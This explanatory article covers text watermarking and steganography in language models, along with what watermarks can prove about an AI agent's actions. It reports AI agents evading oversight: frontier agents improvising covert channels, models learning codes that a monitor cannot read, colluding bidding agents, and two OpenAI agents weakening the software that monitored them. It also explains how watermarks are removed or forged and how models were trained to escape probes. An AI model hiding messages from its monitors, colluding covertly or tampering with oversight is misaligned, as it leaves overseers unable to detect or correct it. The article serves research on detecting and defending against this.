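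Watermarking and steganography differ mainly in what has to stay secret. Anthropic tells the public that Claude's text carries a watermark and keeps only the key secret. Cachin (2000) draws this distinction in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*. People know that a watermarked object contains hidden information, and the mark has to survive their attempts to remove it, whereas a steganographic message fails as soon as an observer notices it. Cachin also distinguishes watermarking, which gives every object the same mark, from fingerprinting, which gives each copy its own mark so that the owner can trace a leak. In text, a multi-bit watermark can serve as a fingerprint.

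| Use of word choice | Who holds the secret | What the words carry | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | The provider | One fact: the text carries the mark | The provider and anyone it admits to the detector |
| Multi-bit watermark | The provider | A short identifier | The provider |
| Instructed watermark | A third party who wrote the instruction | Usually one fact: a model helped write the text | The third party |
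| Steganography by the model | The model and its intended reader | Any short message | The intended reader |

### The prisoners' problem

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) provides the standard illustration of steganography. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape, but a warden reads everything they send each other. If the warden sees any sign of a hidden message, their plan will fail.

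In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), Simmons traces the story to a practical problem in systems for checking compliance with a nuclear test ban. One party transmits messages over a channel that another party hosts. The receiver must be able to tell that the messages are genuine. The host must be able to confirm that they contain only the agreed content, so it gets the means to decrypt them.

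Proving that a message is genuine takes extra bits. In Simmons's example, a 48-bit message comes with 16 more bits for authentication, so a forger who picks an encrypted message at random has one chance in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, of picking an acceptable one. Suppose that every message instead has two valid encrypted forms. The host decrypts either one and finds the agreed content. The receiver also notes which form arrived, and so learns one more bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel because it operates in plain view and the host cannot detect it. The channel weakens authentication, because twice as many encrypted messages are acceptable and a random forgery has one chance in 32,768 of succeeding. In general, hiding ℓ bits this way reduces r bits of authentication to r - ℓ.

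Cachin turned the warden's decision into a statistical test. Let P_C be the probabilities of ordinary messages and P_S the probabilities of messages with something hidden in them. A system is ε-secure if

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)] ≤ ε

where the sum runs over all possible messages x. D, the relative entropy, measures how easily an observer can tell the two kinds of message apart. It is zero only if they have identical probabilities, and then the warden can do no better than guess.

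Any warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least a share 2^(-ε) of the guilty ones, which is 93% when ε = 0.1. But the values of ε add up over independent messages. After 100 messages with ε = 0.1 each, the bound falls to 2^(-10), or about 0.1%, so a sender who is nearly safe in one message may be easy to catch over a long correspondence. The undetectable watermark of Christ and colleagues meets a version of the same standard in which the observer has limited computing power.

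Cachin pointed out that the definition is only as good as the available description of ordinary messages. If ordinary messages were random bits, a message encrypted with a random key as long as itself would count as perfectly secure because it also looks like random bits, but no real warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

### A definition without a sample of ordinary text

That description is hard to obtain for language models. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) explain that the problem is circular when the suspect text is a model's written reasoning, because researchers would first have to know which reasoning contains no hidden message before they could collect a sample of innocent reasoning. Normal reasoning also varies with the model and its training, so a sample from one model may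 not suit another.

Their definition looks at what readers can do with a text. People and programs hide messages for a purpose, so a hidden message should help a reader who can decode it more than a similar reader who cannot. An auditor gives the same task to two models. The receiver may know the code, while the sentinel is a trusted model of comparable ability that does not. Each attempts the task with and without the suspect text:

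benefit = score with the text - score without it

steganographic gap = receiver's benefit - sentinel's benefit

normalised gap = 1 - (sentinel's benefit / receiver's benefit)

A normalised gap of zero means both models get equal use from the text, and a gap of one means only the receiver gets any.

In one test, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips in code words. The text raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that knew half of the code words gained 37 points, for a normalised gap of 0.29. A sentinel that knew none of them gained about four points, for a gap of 0.92. Giving a sentinel more time to reason about the text narrowed the gap, because the sentinel often worked out the code. In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, and the gap grew as they increased the number of training examples from 2,000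 to 6,000.

The size of the gap depends on what the auditor asks. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in some mathematical reasoning but left the numerals alone. The gap was near zero when the auditor wanted the answers, because the sentinel could still find them, but it was large when the question was whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation.

Some concealment does not count as steganography under this definition. In a loan experiment, the correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, but the researchers penalised any explicit mention of it. A model learned to summarise applications in a negative tone if the applicant was English and a positive tone if Welsh. An untrained sentinel could read the tone just as well, with both models reaching 88% accuracy. The summaries hid the reason for the decision from a casual reader but used no private code.

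An auditor can apply the test only if they can intercept the text and show it to both models, observe the responses without real-world harm, and see the text's effect during the test. The test would miss a message that becomes useful only a week later. It could also miss a real code if the sentinel is much weaker than the receiver. Such a sentinel sometimes gained more from a text than the receiver did because it needed more help, which produced a negative gap. Conversely, a receiver that is better at following long arguments could produce a positive gap even when the text contains no code.

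To check for hidden reasoning, Anthropic has another model paraphrase the reasoning. It then trains one copy of a base model on the original and another on the paraphrase, and compares their performance. If the wording carried hidden content, the copy trained on the original should do better. Anwar and colleagues object that some codes survive paraphrasing, and that a paraphraser can drop legitimate steps. The test can therefore miss a code or suggest one that isn't there.

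### How entropy limits the message

A hidden message cannot contain more information than the choices that carry it. If the text is to keep its ordinary word frequencies, then on average

hidden bits ≤ H₁ + H₂ + ... + H_T

where H_t is the entropy of the choice at token t and T is the length of the text. A 32-bit identifier, which is enough to distinguish four billion accounts, takes at least 32 even choices between two words or about 400 choices at 99 to 1. A sender can exceed the limit by using unlikely words more often than normal, but then Cachin's measure rises and the text becomes easier to detect.

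The limit applies to choices of content as well as wording. If a model can name any river as an example, its choice of river can carry part of a hidden message, and a paraphrase would leave the river unchanged. This helps explain why paraphrasing disrupts some hidden messages and not others.

In practice, a message takes more text than the limit suggests, because the reader needs enough evidence to rule out other messages. Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorMark*, calculated this evidence for multi-bit watermarks in a simplified case with a vocabulary of two tokens. If each possible message has its own key, the true message outscores a wrong one by an average of

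ln(2) × H

per token. That is 0.69 for an even choice and 0.056 for a 99-to-1 choice. Their own scheme doubles the lead when there are two possible messages, because a word that counts in favour of one counts against the other. With more than two messages, they cannot all be opposites.

### A provider's message

A provider can write a message into its own watermark. Jiang and colleagues suggest recording the model's identity, the time of writing or the context of use. The sampler adjusts its keyed random numbers according to the message, and the detector uses the key to find which possible message best fits the text.

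Reading a message is harder than detecting whether a mark is present, because the detector has to rule out every other possible message. Providers can split the message into short parts and assign each token to one of them, but each part then needs enough tokens of its own. Jiang and colleagues' scheme spreads the tokens evenly among the parts to ensure this. Errors still accumulate across parts. If a message has twelve parts and the detector reads each one correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it reads the whole message correctly about 89% of the time.

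The model only supplies its usual word probabilities in this process, so the text could carry an account number that was never given to the model.

### A third party's instruction

Someone who controls neither the model nor its sampler can ask the model to leave a pattern in its text. *In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to peer review, where conference organisers may want to know which reviewers had a model write their reviews but have no access to the models involved. In one case study, Liu and colleagues modified the submitted manuscript so that, if a reviewer gave it to a model, the model would watermark the review without the reviewer's knowledge.

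The method works only if the model follows the instruction and still writes a good answer. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a benchmark with three families of marking instructions. None of the 14 models tested, including leading commercial ones, produced both a detectable mark and a good answer across all three.

At a false alarm rate of 1%, training raised the average detection rate from 10% to 97% for the open model Qwen3-14B and from 34% to 97% for GPT-OSS-20B, while the quality of the answers stayed high. The training required neither a stronger model nor human labels. The untrained models' poor results therefore reflect a lack of training more than a limit on what models of that size can do.

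An instructed watermark carries a single fact, spread over a whole text, and its reader knows what to look for. A model that cannot keep up such a pattern on request is therefore unlikely to manage a longer hidden message with the same method.

### A message from the model itself

A model could not write a message into its provider's watermark without the key, because it could not compute which of two suitable words would score higher. The detector could not distinguish its choices from chance.

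A model can also hide a message in its word choice without the provider's key, as long as it shares a rule for reading the message with the intended reader. That reader may be another agent, a person or the same model at a later point. In the last case, called hidden reasoning, the model leaves itself notes in text that a monitor takes for something else. The provider's watermark detector would not reveal any of these messages, because it tests only for the provider's own pattern.

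A hidden message would still use the same freedom in word choice that the watermark relies on. To ensure that the sampler draws a particular word, the model must make that word almost certain, which leaves the key almost no influence over that choice. Simmons's treaty channel had a similar trade-off, since each hidden bit removed a bit of authentication. But a few signalling words in a long report would hardly affect the watermark, so a weak watermark would be poor evidence of a hidden message.

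### Ability and inclination

In early 2026, Anwar and colleagues described language models' steganographic abilities as nascent. In earlier studies they review, researchers prompted or fine-tuned models to use explicit codes. Models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse as the text became more complex. Some models had also begun to use strange wording in their reasoning without being asked to. Anwar and colleagues show an example from OpenAI's o3 and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at a code.

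Most of this evidence shows whether a model can hide a message when a researcher asks it to, not how often it would do so during ordinary work. OpenAI found no evidence of concealed reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, but *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that frontier agents do improvise covert channels at test time, when they are running rather than being trained.

Training could incline a model to hide messages. Anwar and colleagues cite research in which hidden communication arose when developers trained models against an overseer. If a model earns reward for solving a task and loses it when a monitor flags its reasoning, it earns the most by using wording that is useful to it but means nothing to the monitor. The model can learn such a code even if nobody asks for one and it has no wider aim of escaping oversight.

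### Signals inside a model

An observer who cannot find a message in the text may still find signs of it inside the model. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) studied a threat to organisations that run open models on their own machines to keep their prompts private. Someone could tamper with the model beforehand, training it to encode secrets from those prompts in its public replies, where an outsider who knows the code can read them.

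Tests of a model's text are a weak defense against hidden messages. They look for changes in how the model writes, but all fine-tuning causes such changes. Westphal and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to leak secrets without changing its writing more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

They therefore used linear probes, simple statistical models trained to extract a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the secret from the later layers of the altered models with up to 33% higher accuracy than from the original models. The signal remained in a control experiment where nobody could decode the secret from the text, so the probes can reveal hidden messages that an analyst cannot read.

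The method requires access to the model's weights, an unaltered copy for comparison and test prompts with known secrets. An organisation can meet these requirements with an open model, but a customer of Claude or ChatGPT cannot. In a follow-up, *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained models to escape the probes, then restored detection with test prompts that left less room for variation in wording. In both studies, the researchers trained the models to hide messages, so the results do not show whether probes would catch a model that devised a code by itself.

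### Tests on groups of agents

When agents from different companies work on a shared platform, no operator can inspect the others' models. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of suppliers' agents that bid for contracts. Some of them might secretly agree on who wins each round. This would take only a few bits, which they could hide in the phrasing or timing of their bids, and each bid would look reasonable by itself.

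Ghanem proposes statistical tests that treat the group as the unit. One measures whether an agent's messages help predict the outcome over many runs. Another shuffles the agents' identities. If the agents are not colluding, it should make little difference which agent sent which message, so the detector computes

z = (observed statistic - average after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling

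and a large z suggests that particular agents are coordinating. Further tests cover the timing of messages and the use of tools. The detector combines all of these, and its alarm threshold comes from control runs without collusion, at a false alarm rate of 1% or 0.1%.

The control runs have to be realistic. Two honest suppliers facing the same rise in steel prices will also change their bids together, and the detector would flag them if the control runs contained no such events.

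Ghanem's theory predicts that when agents communicate secretly below a certain rate, no test of their behaviour can do better than chance. Agents could also spread a message over several sessions, which Ghanem says current methods largely miss. The paper describes an experiment to measure the tests' accuracy, but its results are placeholders, so the accuracy is unknown.

### Traits passed through training data

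Text can also influence a model through a pattern that nobody put there on purpose. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026). They told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain number sequence and trained a "student" copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt had no comparable effect.

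More serious traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues made a teacher by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make models behave badly in unrelated areas. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. Nearly 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, and some called for crime and violence. The rate was below 1% for students of well-behaved teachers and zero for the original GPT-4.1. When the student was trained on correct solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered for any sign of misalignment, the rate was about 8%.

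The teacher did not encode a message for the student. Cloud and colleagues contrast their finding with steganography, in which the sender hides information deliberately, and they offer a mathematical explanation that requires no intention. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and one small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. The student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's output on some unrelated data. If squared error measures the quality of the imitation, the student's change is

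Δ_S ∝ JᵀJ Δ_T

where J describes how the model's output on that data responds to small changes in its weights. Multiplying the two changes together gives

Δ_T · Δ_S ∝ ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher. Except in the rare case where the product is exactly zero, it also gets slightly better at whatever the teacher's step had trained, even if the data has nothing to do with it. The data affects the result only through J, and its meaning plays no part.

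The argument depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point, and the experimental results are consistent with this. Students reliably picked up a preference only from teachers built on the same base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also influenced each other, but they reportedly share a starting point. If the numbers had contained a subtle reference to owls, other models should have been able to pick it up too.

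The effect also depended on training. When Cloud and colleagues put the same numbers into a model's prompt instead, its preferences did not change. An agent therefore could not use this effect to sway another agent in conversation, though an ordinary hidden message would work if the recipient knew the code. The risk arises when companies train new models on the output of older ones, as they routinely do. A search for codes would find none, so Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations also track where models and training data come from.

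Researchers dispute how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in open models. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing text that states what a model is. An open Qwen model initially mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about its favourite animal. After training under Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure rose to as much as 50% when testing used the same prompt, but never went above about 13% when testing used no system prompt. When both training and testing used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the figure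 reached 98%.

These results do not contradict the theorem, which gives the direction of one small training step but not its size. A slight shift towards the teacher may be too weak to change any answer, and real training takes many steps. The results also do not settle what happened in the GPT-4.1 experiments, because Cloud and colleagues ran those through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

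## What a watermark can prove about an AI agent's actions

Consider an invented case. Someone changes a supplier's bank details in a company's accounts system and emails the supplier to confirm, and the next payment goes to a stranger. The company runs 40 agents on Claude, its staff also write with Claude, and Anthropic's detector finds the watermark in the confirmation email. The company might draw any of four conclusions:

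1. Claude processed the text.
2. Claude wrote the text, and so supplied its content as well as its wording.
3. A particular one of the 40 agents wrote it.
4. A particular person or organisation is responsible for it.

The watermark supports only the claim that Claude processed the text, since an employee could have drafted the email and asked Claude to rewrite it.

The watermark also doesn't identify which agent wrote the email. As far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, all 40 agents write with the same key, so the detector would give the same result whichever of them sent it. A separate key for each customer would identify the company but not the agent. Responsibility depends on facts that no watermark in the text can record, such as who gave the agent its instructions and who let it edit bank details. If a fraudster had hidden an instruction in an invoice that the agent read, the fraudster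 would be to blame for the email the agent wrote.

The harmful change to the bank details left no watermark. An agent makes that change by sending the accounts system a short structured command with a field name and an account number. Nearly every token in the command is fixed, so a watermark has few token choices to alter. Program code has the same weakness. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) describes systems in which one agent passes its internal numerical state, known as the KV cache, directly to the next instead of sending text. The transfer involves no token sampling, so it can't carry a text watermark.

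### How much a test result is worth

Even for the claim that Claude was involved, the value of a test result depends on how often people forge and remove marks. Suppose a detector catches 95% of marked text and wrongly flags 0.1% of other text. The strength of a positive result is the ratio

Pr(mark found | Claude involved) / Pr(mark found | Claude not involved) = 0.95 / 0.001 = 950

An investigator multiplies this ratio by the odds before the test to get the odds that Claude was involved. If Claude had a part in half of the company's emails, a positive result raises the odds from even to 950 to 1. If it had a part in only one email in 1,000, a positive result raises the chance to just under half.

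Now suppose that 1% of the texts Claude had no part in carry a forged mark, which the detector catches as often as a real one. The ratio becomes

0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91

and the email that started at one in 1,000 ends at about one in twelve. A better detector would hardly help. Even if it never flagged an unmarked text by mistake, the ratio could not exceed 100, because forged marks alone would account for one positive result per hundred texts.

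A missing mark is weaker evidence than a detected one, even if nobody has removed any marks. The detector misses 5% of marked texts and correctly finds no mark in 99.9% of unmarked texts, so a negative result is about 20 times as likely if Claude wasn't involved as if it was. If someone strips the mark from half of the marked texts, the detector finds no mark in more than half of Claude's texts, and the ratio falls below 2 to 1.

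| Assumption | Mark found: odds for involvement | Mark missing: odds against involvement |
|---|---|---|
| No forgery or removal | 950 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 1% of other texts carry a forged mark | 91 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Half of marked texts lose their mark | 476 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Both | 45 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

By the same arithmetic, the mark is much weaker evidence of authorship. Suppose that no marks are forged, but that Claude rewrote one in ten of the emails whose content came from a person. Those emails carry a real mark, so the ratio for "Claude wrote it" against "a person wrote it" is 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.001), or about 10. For "agent 17 wrote it" against "agent 18 wrote it", the ratio is exactly 1.

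Testing more messages helps rule out accidental false alarms more than forgery. If ten emails from the same sender all test positive for the watermark, an accident is very unlikely, but a forger who can mark one email can probably mark all ten.

### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to mark AI-generated text and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

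The law is meant to address only the first of the four claims. In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) explains that marking focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content". It says providers should not process information about the creator for marking or detection.

The guidelines also exempt most of an agent's activity from the duty to mark, because the purpose is to protect people from deception. Providers do not have to mark an agent's reasoning, its web requests and browser actions, source code, or messages that only other machines will read. In the invented case, the email to the supplier needs a mark, but the command that changed the bank details does not, nor does any message in which one agent told another to send it. The guidelines also exempt grammar correction and translation, so Anthropic's mark on a translation goes further than the law requires,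 and not every mark is a legal declaration of AI authorship.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) turns the Article into specific measures. Companies sign it voluntarily, and signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Because such text cannot carry metadata, a watermark alone is enough, but a PDF or Word file also needs signed metadata.

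Signatories to the Code must test their marks against ordinary changes, including word substitution, paraphrase and translation to another language and back. They must also test against deliberate copying, removal and modification, and measure whether their tools can detect that someone has altered a mark to misrepresent where a text came from. The Code sets no minimum detection rate, and until recognised benchmarks exist, each company reports results on its own. Two providers could therefore both comply with marks of very different strength.

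The Code's clause on terms of service covers only metadata, although the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* says providers must forbid users to remove the watermark. A separate clause bars signatories from offering or promoting tools whose purpose is to get around any of the machine-readable marks. Neither clause addresses a model that weakens its own mark while doing something else.

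Signatories must offer a free detector. For free-form text, they may limit access to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results can be unreliable and misleading. The European Commission intends this restriction to end when better detectors exist.

Investigators currently have to guess which company's detector to try. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signpost in the text that indicates which detector to use. A model could also read the signpost and learn whose mark the passage was supposed to carry, but not whether the mark was still strong enough to detect.

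### Who runs the test

ArentFox Schiff points out that only the provider can confirm a test result. In the bank case, Anthropic would be testing whether its own model had taken part in a fraud. The company would also have to upload a confidential email to find out.

The Code deals with both problems partly through promises. A provider must delete submitted text straight after the test and, on request, supply a signed copy of the result with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint of the text. The signature proves what the detector reported about that text, but not that the detector calculated the result correctly.

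*VOW* replaces some of this trust with cryptography. Before it marks any text, the provider publishes a signed record that commits it to one key and one exact test. An auditor who wants to check an email then proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor splits the email into pairs, each made up of a word and the words before it, and scrambles every pair with a random number.
2. The provider's service applies the secret key to the scrambled pairs and returns the results, with a proof that it used the key it had committed to.
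3. The auditor checks the proof, unscrambles the results and learns which words are on the green list.
4. The auditor counts the green words and calculates the test result.

The service learns how many pairs there were but nothing more about the email. It can refuse to answer, but it can't give a wrong answer without being detected. A court could later repeat the check using the email, the public record and the saved exchange, without the key or the provider's help.

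In tests with a target of one false alarm in 100,000, this method flagged six of a million unmarked texts and detected 99.4% of marked 200-token passages. With that detection rate and the target false-alarm rate, the earlier calculation would make a positive result about 100,000 times more likely if the model was involved. If 1% of other texts carried forged marks, however, the ratio would again fall to about 100.

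The researchers also showed that someone without the key could use a detector's answers to forge text that passes as watermarked, and this worked on all three green-list detectors they tried. A positive result is therefore evidence of the provider's involvement only if the key stayed inside the declared system and nobody used the detector to help assemble the text. The method also can't show that a provider marks everything it has declared it will mark. Checking that would require sampling the provider's output.

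Wider access to detectors would give a forger, or an agent with network access, more chances to learn from their results. The Code encourages limits on the number of queries, which would slow such an attack but not prevent it.

### Tracing and privacy

A watermark could reveal more about who sent a text if it carried an account number, but then every ordinary user's text would carry one too. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) instead describes a watermark that measures how much of a large collection came from a model while revealing very little about any single text.

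It adapts a survey technique for sensitive questions in which people randomise their answers, so that no single answer is incriminating but the average is still informative. The sampler writes a complete response, and the key assigns the whole response to green or red. The system always returns a green response. It returns a red one with probability e^(-ε) and otherwise writes a new response and repeats the process. For any key, the chance of each response then stays within the limits

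e^(-ε) ≤ Pr(response with the mark) / Pr(response without it) ≤ e^ε

so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

With ε = 1 and half of all possible responses green, about 73% of watermarked responses are green, compared with 50% of other texts. A green result therefore multiplies the odds that the model wrote a text by only about 1.5, compared with 950 for the ordinary detector. But if 5,460 of 10,000 product reviews were green, an analyst could estimate that the model wrote about a fifth of them.

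On a standard collection of web text, Han and Hashimoto estimated the marked share with a typical error of about four percentage points at a privacy setting of ε = 1. With only 100 student-style essays and weaker privacy (ε = 2), the error was about eleven points.

Such a mark would let a regulator estimate how much of a market's text comes from AI, but it would not help the company with its one email. Its privacy limit also applies to each text separately, so the protection weakens as an account's messages accumulate. If an investigator knew that 100 different messages came from the same account and about 73 were green, that would be strong evidence that the model was involved, because unmarked text would produce that many green messages less than once in 100,000 tries. An agent that writes all day under one name would therefore have much less privacy than a person who used the model once.

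### Records outside the model's reach

Other evidence can identify an agent more directly, though each kind depends on trusting someone and fails in its own way.

| Evidence | What it can show | Whom an investigator has to trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A provider's model processed the text | The provider | Rewriting, short text, forgery |
| Provider's log | The model produced this exact output at this time | The provider | Deletion, later edits to the text |
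| Signed record | The holder of a key vouched for this content, and nobody has changed it since | Whoever guards the key | A compromised agent signs false content |
| Agent identifier | Which agent acted, and for whom | The issuer and keeper of the credential | Theft, sharing, an agent that never presents it |
| Mark on behaviour | A marked agent probably chose this series of actions | The holder of the key | Short tasks, tasks with only one sensible course |

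A log of a model's output can settle almost completely whether the model wrote a long email, because two people are very unlikely to write the same 300 words by chance. A match on a short, common sentence such as "Please see the attached invoice" would mean nothing. The Code makes logging optional for providers and restricts it to the model's output. It also gives customers control over what the provider logs and how long it keeps the records. That control protects honest customers, but it could also let a dishonest one have the evidence deleted.

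The receiving system keeps logs too. In the bank case, the accounts system's log would show which login changed the details and when. An agent could not alter that log unless someone had given it administrator rights. Records in the agent's own workspace are less secure, as OpenAI found when two of its agents weakened the software monitoring them.

Signed records protect against changes made after signing. Beheshti and Xu cite an experiment by Brito and Baquero on transfers of internal state between agents, in which the signature check accepted all 774 honest transfers and rejected all 295 that someone had altered in transit. But an agent that was already compromised could sign false content, and the signature would still be valid.

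Beheshti and Xu's own method puts a pattern into the transferred state, using a different key for each agent. It verified all 1,500 transfers in a test with four agents and raised no false alarms. A match identifies the agent by its role, which a provider's text watermark cannot do. The method works only where one operator has full access to every agent, and a compromised agent could still use its own key to mark corrupted output. The researchers partly address that weakness by checking the pattern again at later stages.

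Identifiers come closest to establishing responsibility. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an agent dealing with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. An invisible watermark does not satisfy this duty, because people can't see it. The guidelines suggest digital wallets that store signed statements of an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do, as one way to make the disclosure verifiable.

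If all 40 agents shared one login, though, even a perfect credential would identify only the shared account. A credential also can't show that the company approved this particular change to the bank details, because it shows only what an agent had permission to do in general.

Watermarks on an agent's behaviour could cover tool calls, where text watermarks are weakest. In the designs that Beheshti and Xu summarise, a key is used to bias the agent slightly towards some plans or tools over others that would work equally well, and a detector tests the resulting series of actions. Some designs encode an identifier for the agent, and others are meant to keep the watermark detectable when part of the record is lost.

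The entropy limit on text should also apply to actions. There may be only one sensible way to change a bank detail, and a task with 20 tool calls gives a detector no more choices to test than a sentence of 20 tokens. These watermarks therefore seem better suited to checking days of an agent's work than a single suspicious action.

### One signal among several

OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) argues for using several provenance signals together on images, and plain text needs this combination even more. The supplier in the bank case has only the email and no right to see the company's logs. Someone with access to the detector could test the email for a watermark, and the supplier could then learn which provider to ask for more evidence.

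Using several signals also makes tampering harder to hide. To remove its mark, an agent would usually have to send the email to an unmarked model first, and that transfer could appear in a network log. An agent that deleted its own activity records might still leave a watermark that contradicted what it said it did. This benefit depends on the signals failing independently. A provider that controls both the log and the detector could falsify both, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence than agreement with the accounts system.

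Critics have good reasons to doubt that people will use the results so carefully. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list problems with attribution and control over detectors among the main barriers to adopting watermarks. They see more promise in narrow uses where a trusted party, such as a conference organiser, specifically needs the test. ArentFox Schiff expects watermark results to appear in disputes over authorship and advises writers to keep records of how they used AI.

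The greater danger with agents is that a negative result clears one that was involved. Honest agents have no reason to remove their marks, so missing marks will be concentrated among agents that tampered. If agents that meant to hide their part removed the marks from 95% of their messages, a missing mark would count only 1.05 to 1 against their involvement, which is almost no evidence. An investigator who relied on the usual 20 to 1 would dismiss the agents that deserved a closer look.

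In the bank case, the company would do better to start with the accounts system's log and trace the login to whoever used it. The watermark could then help check a specific point, such as an employee's claim to have written the confirmation email without Claude.
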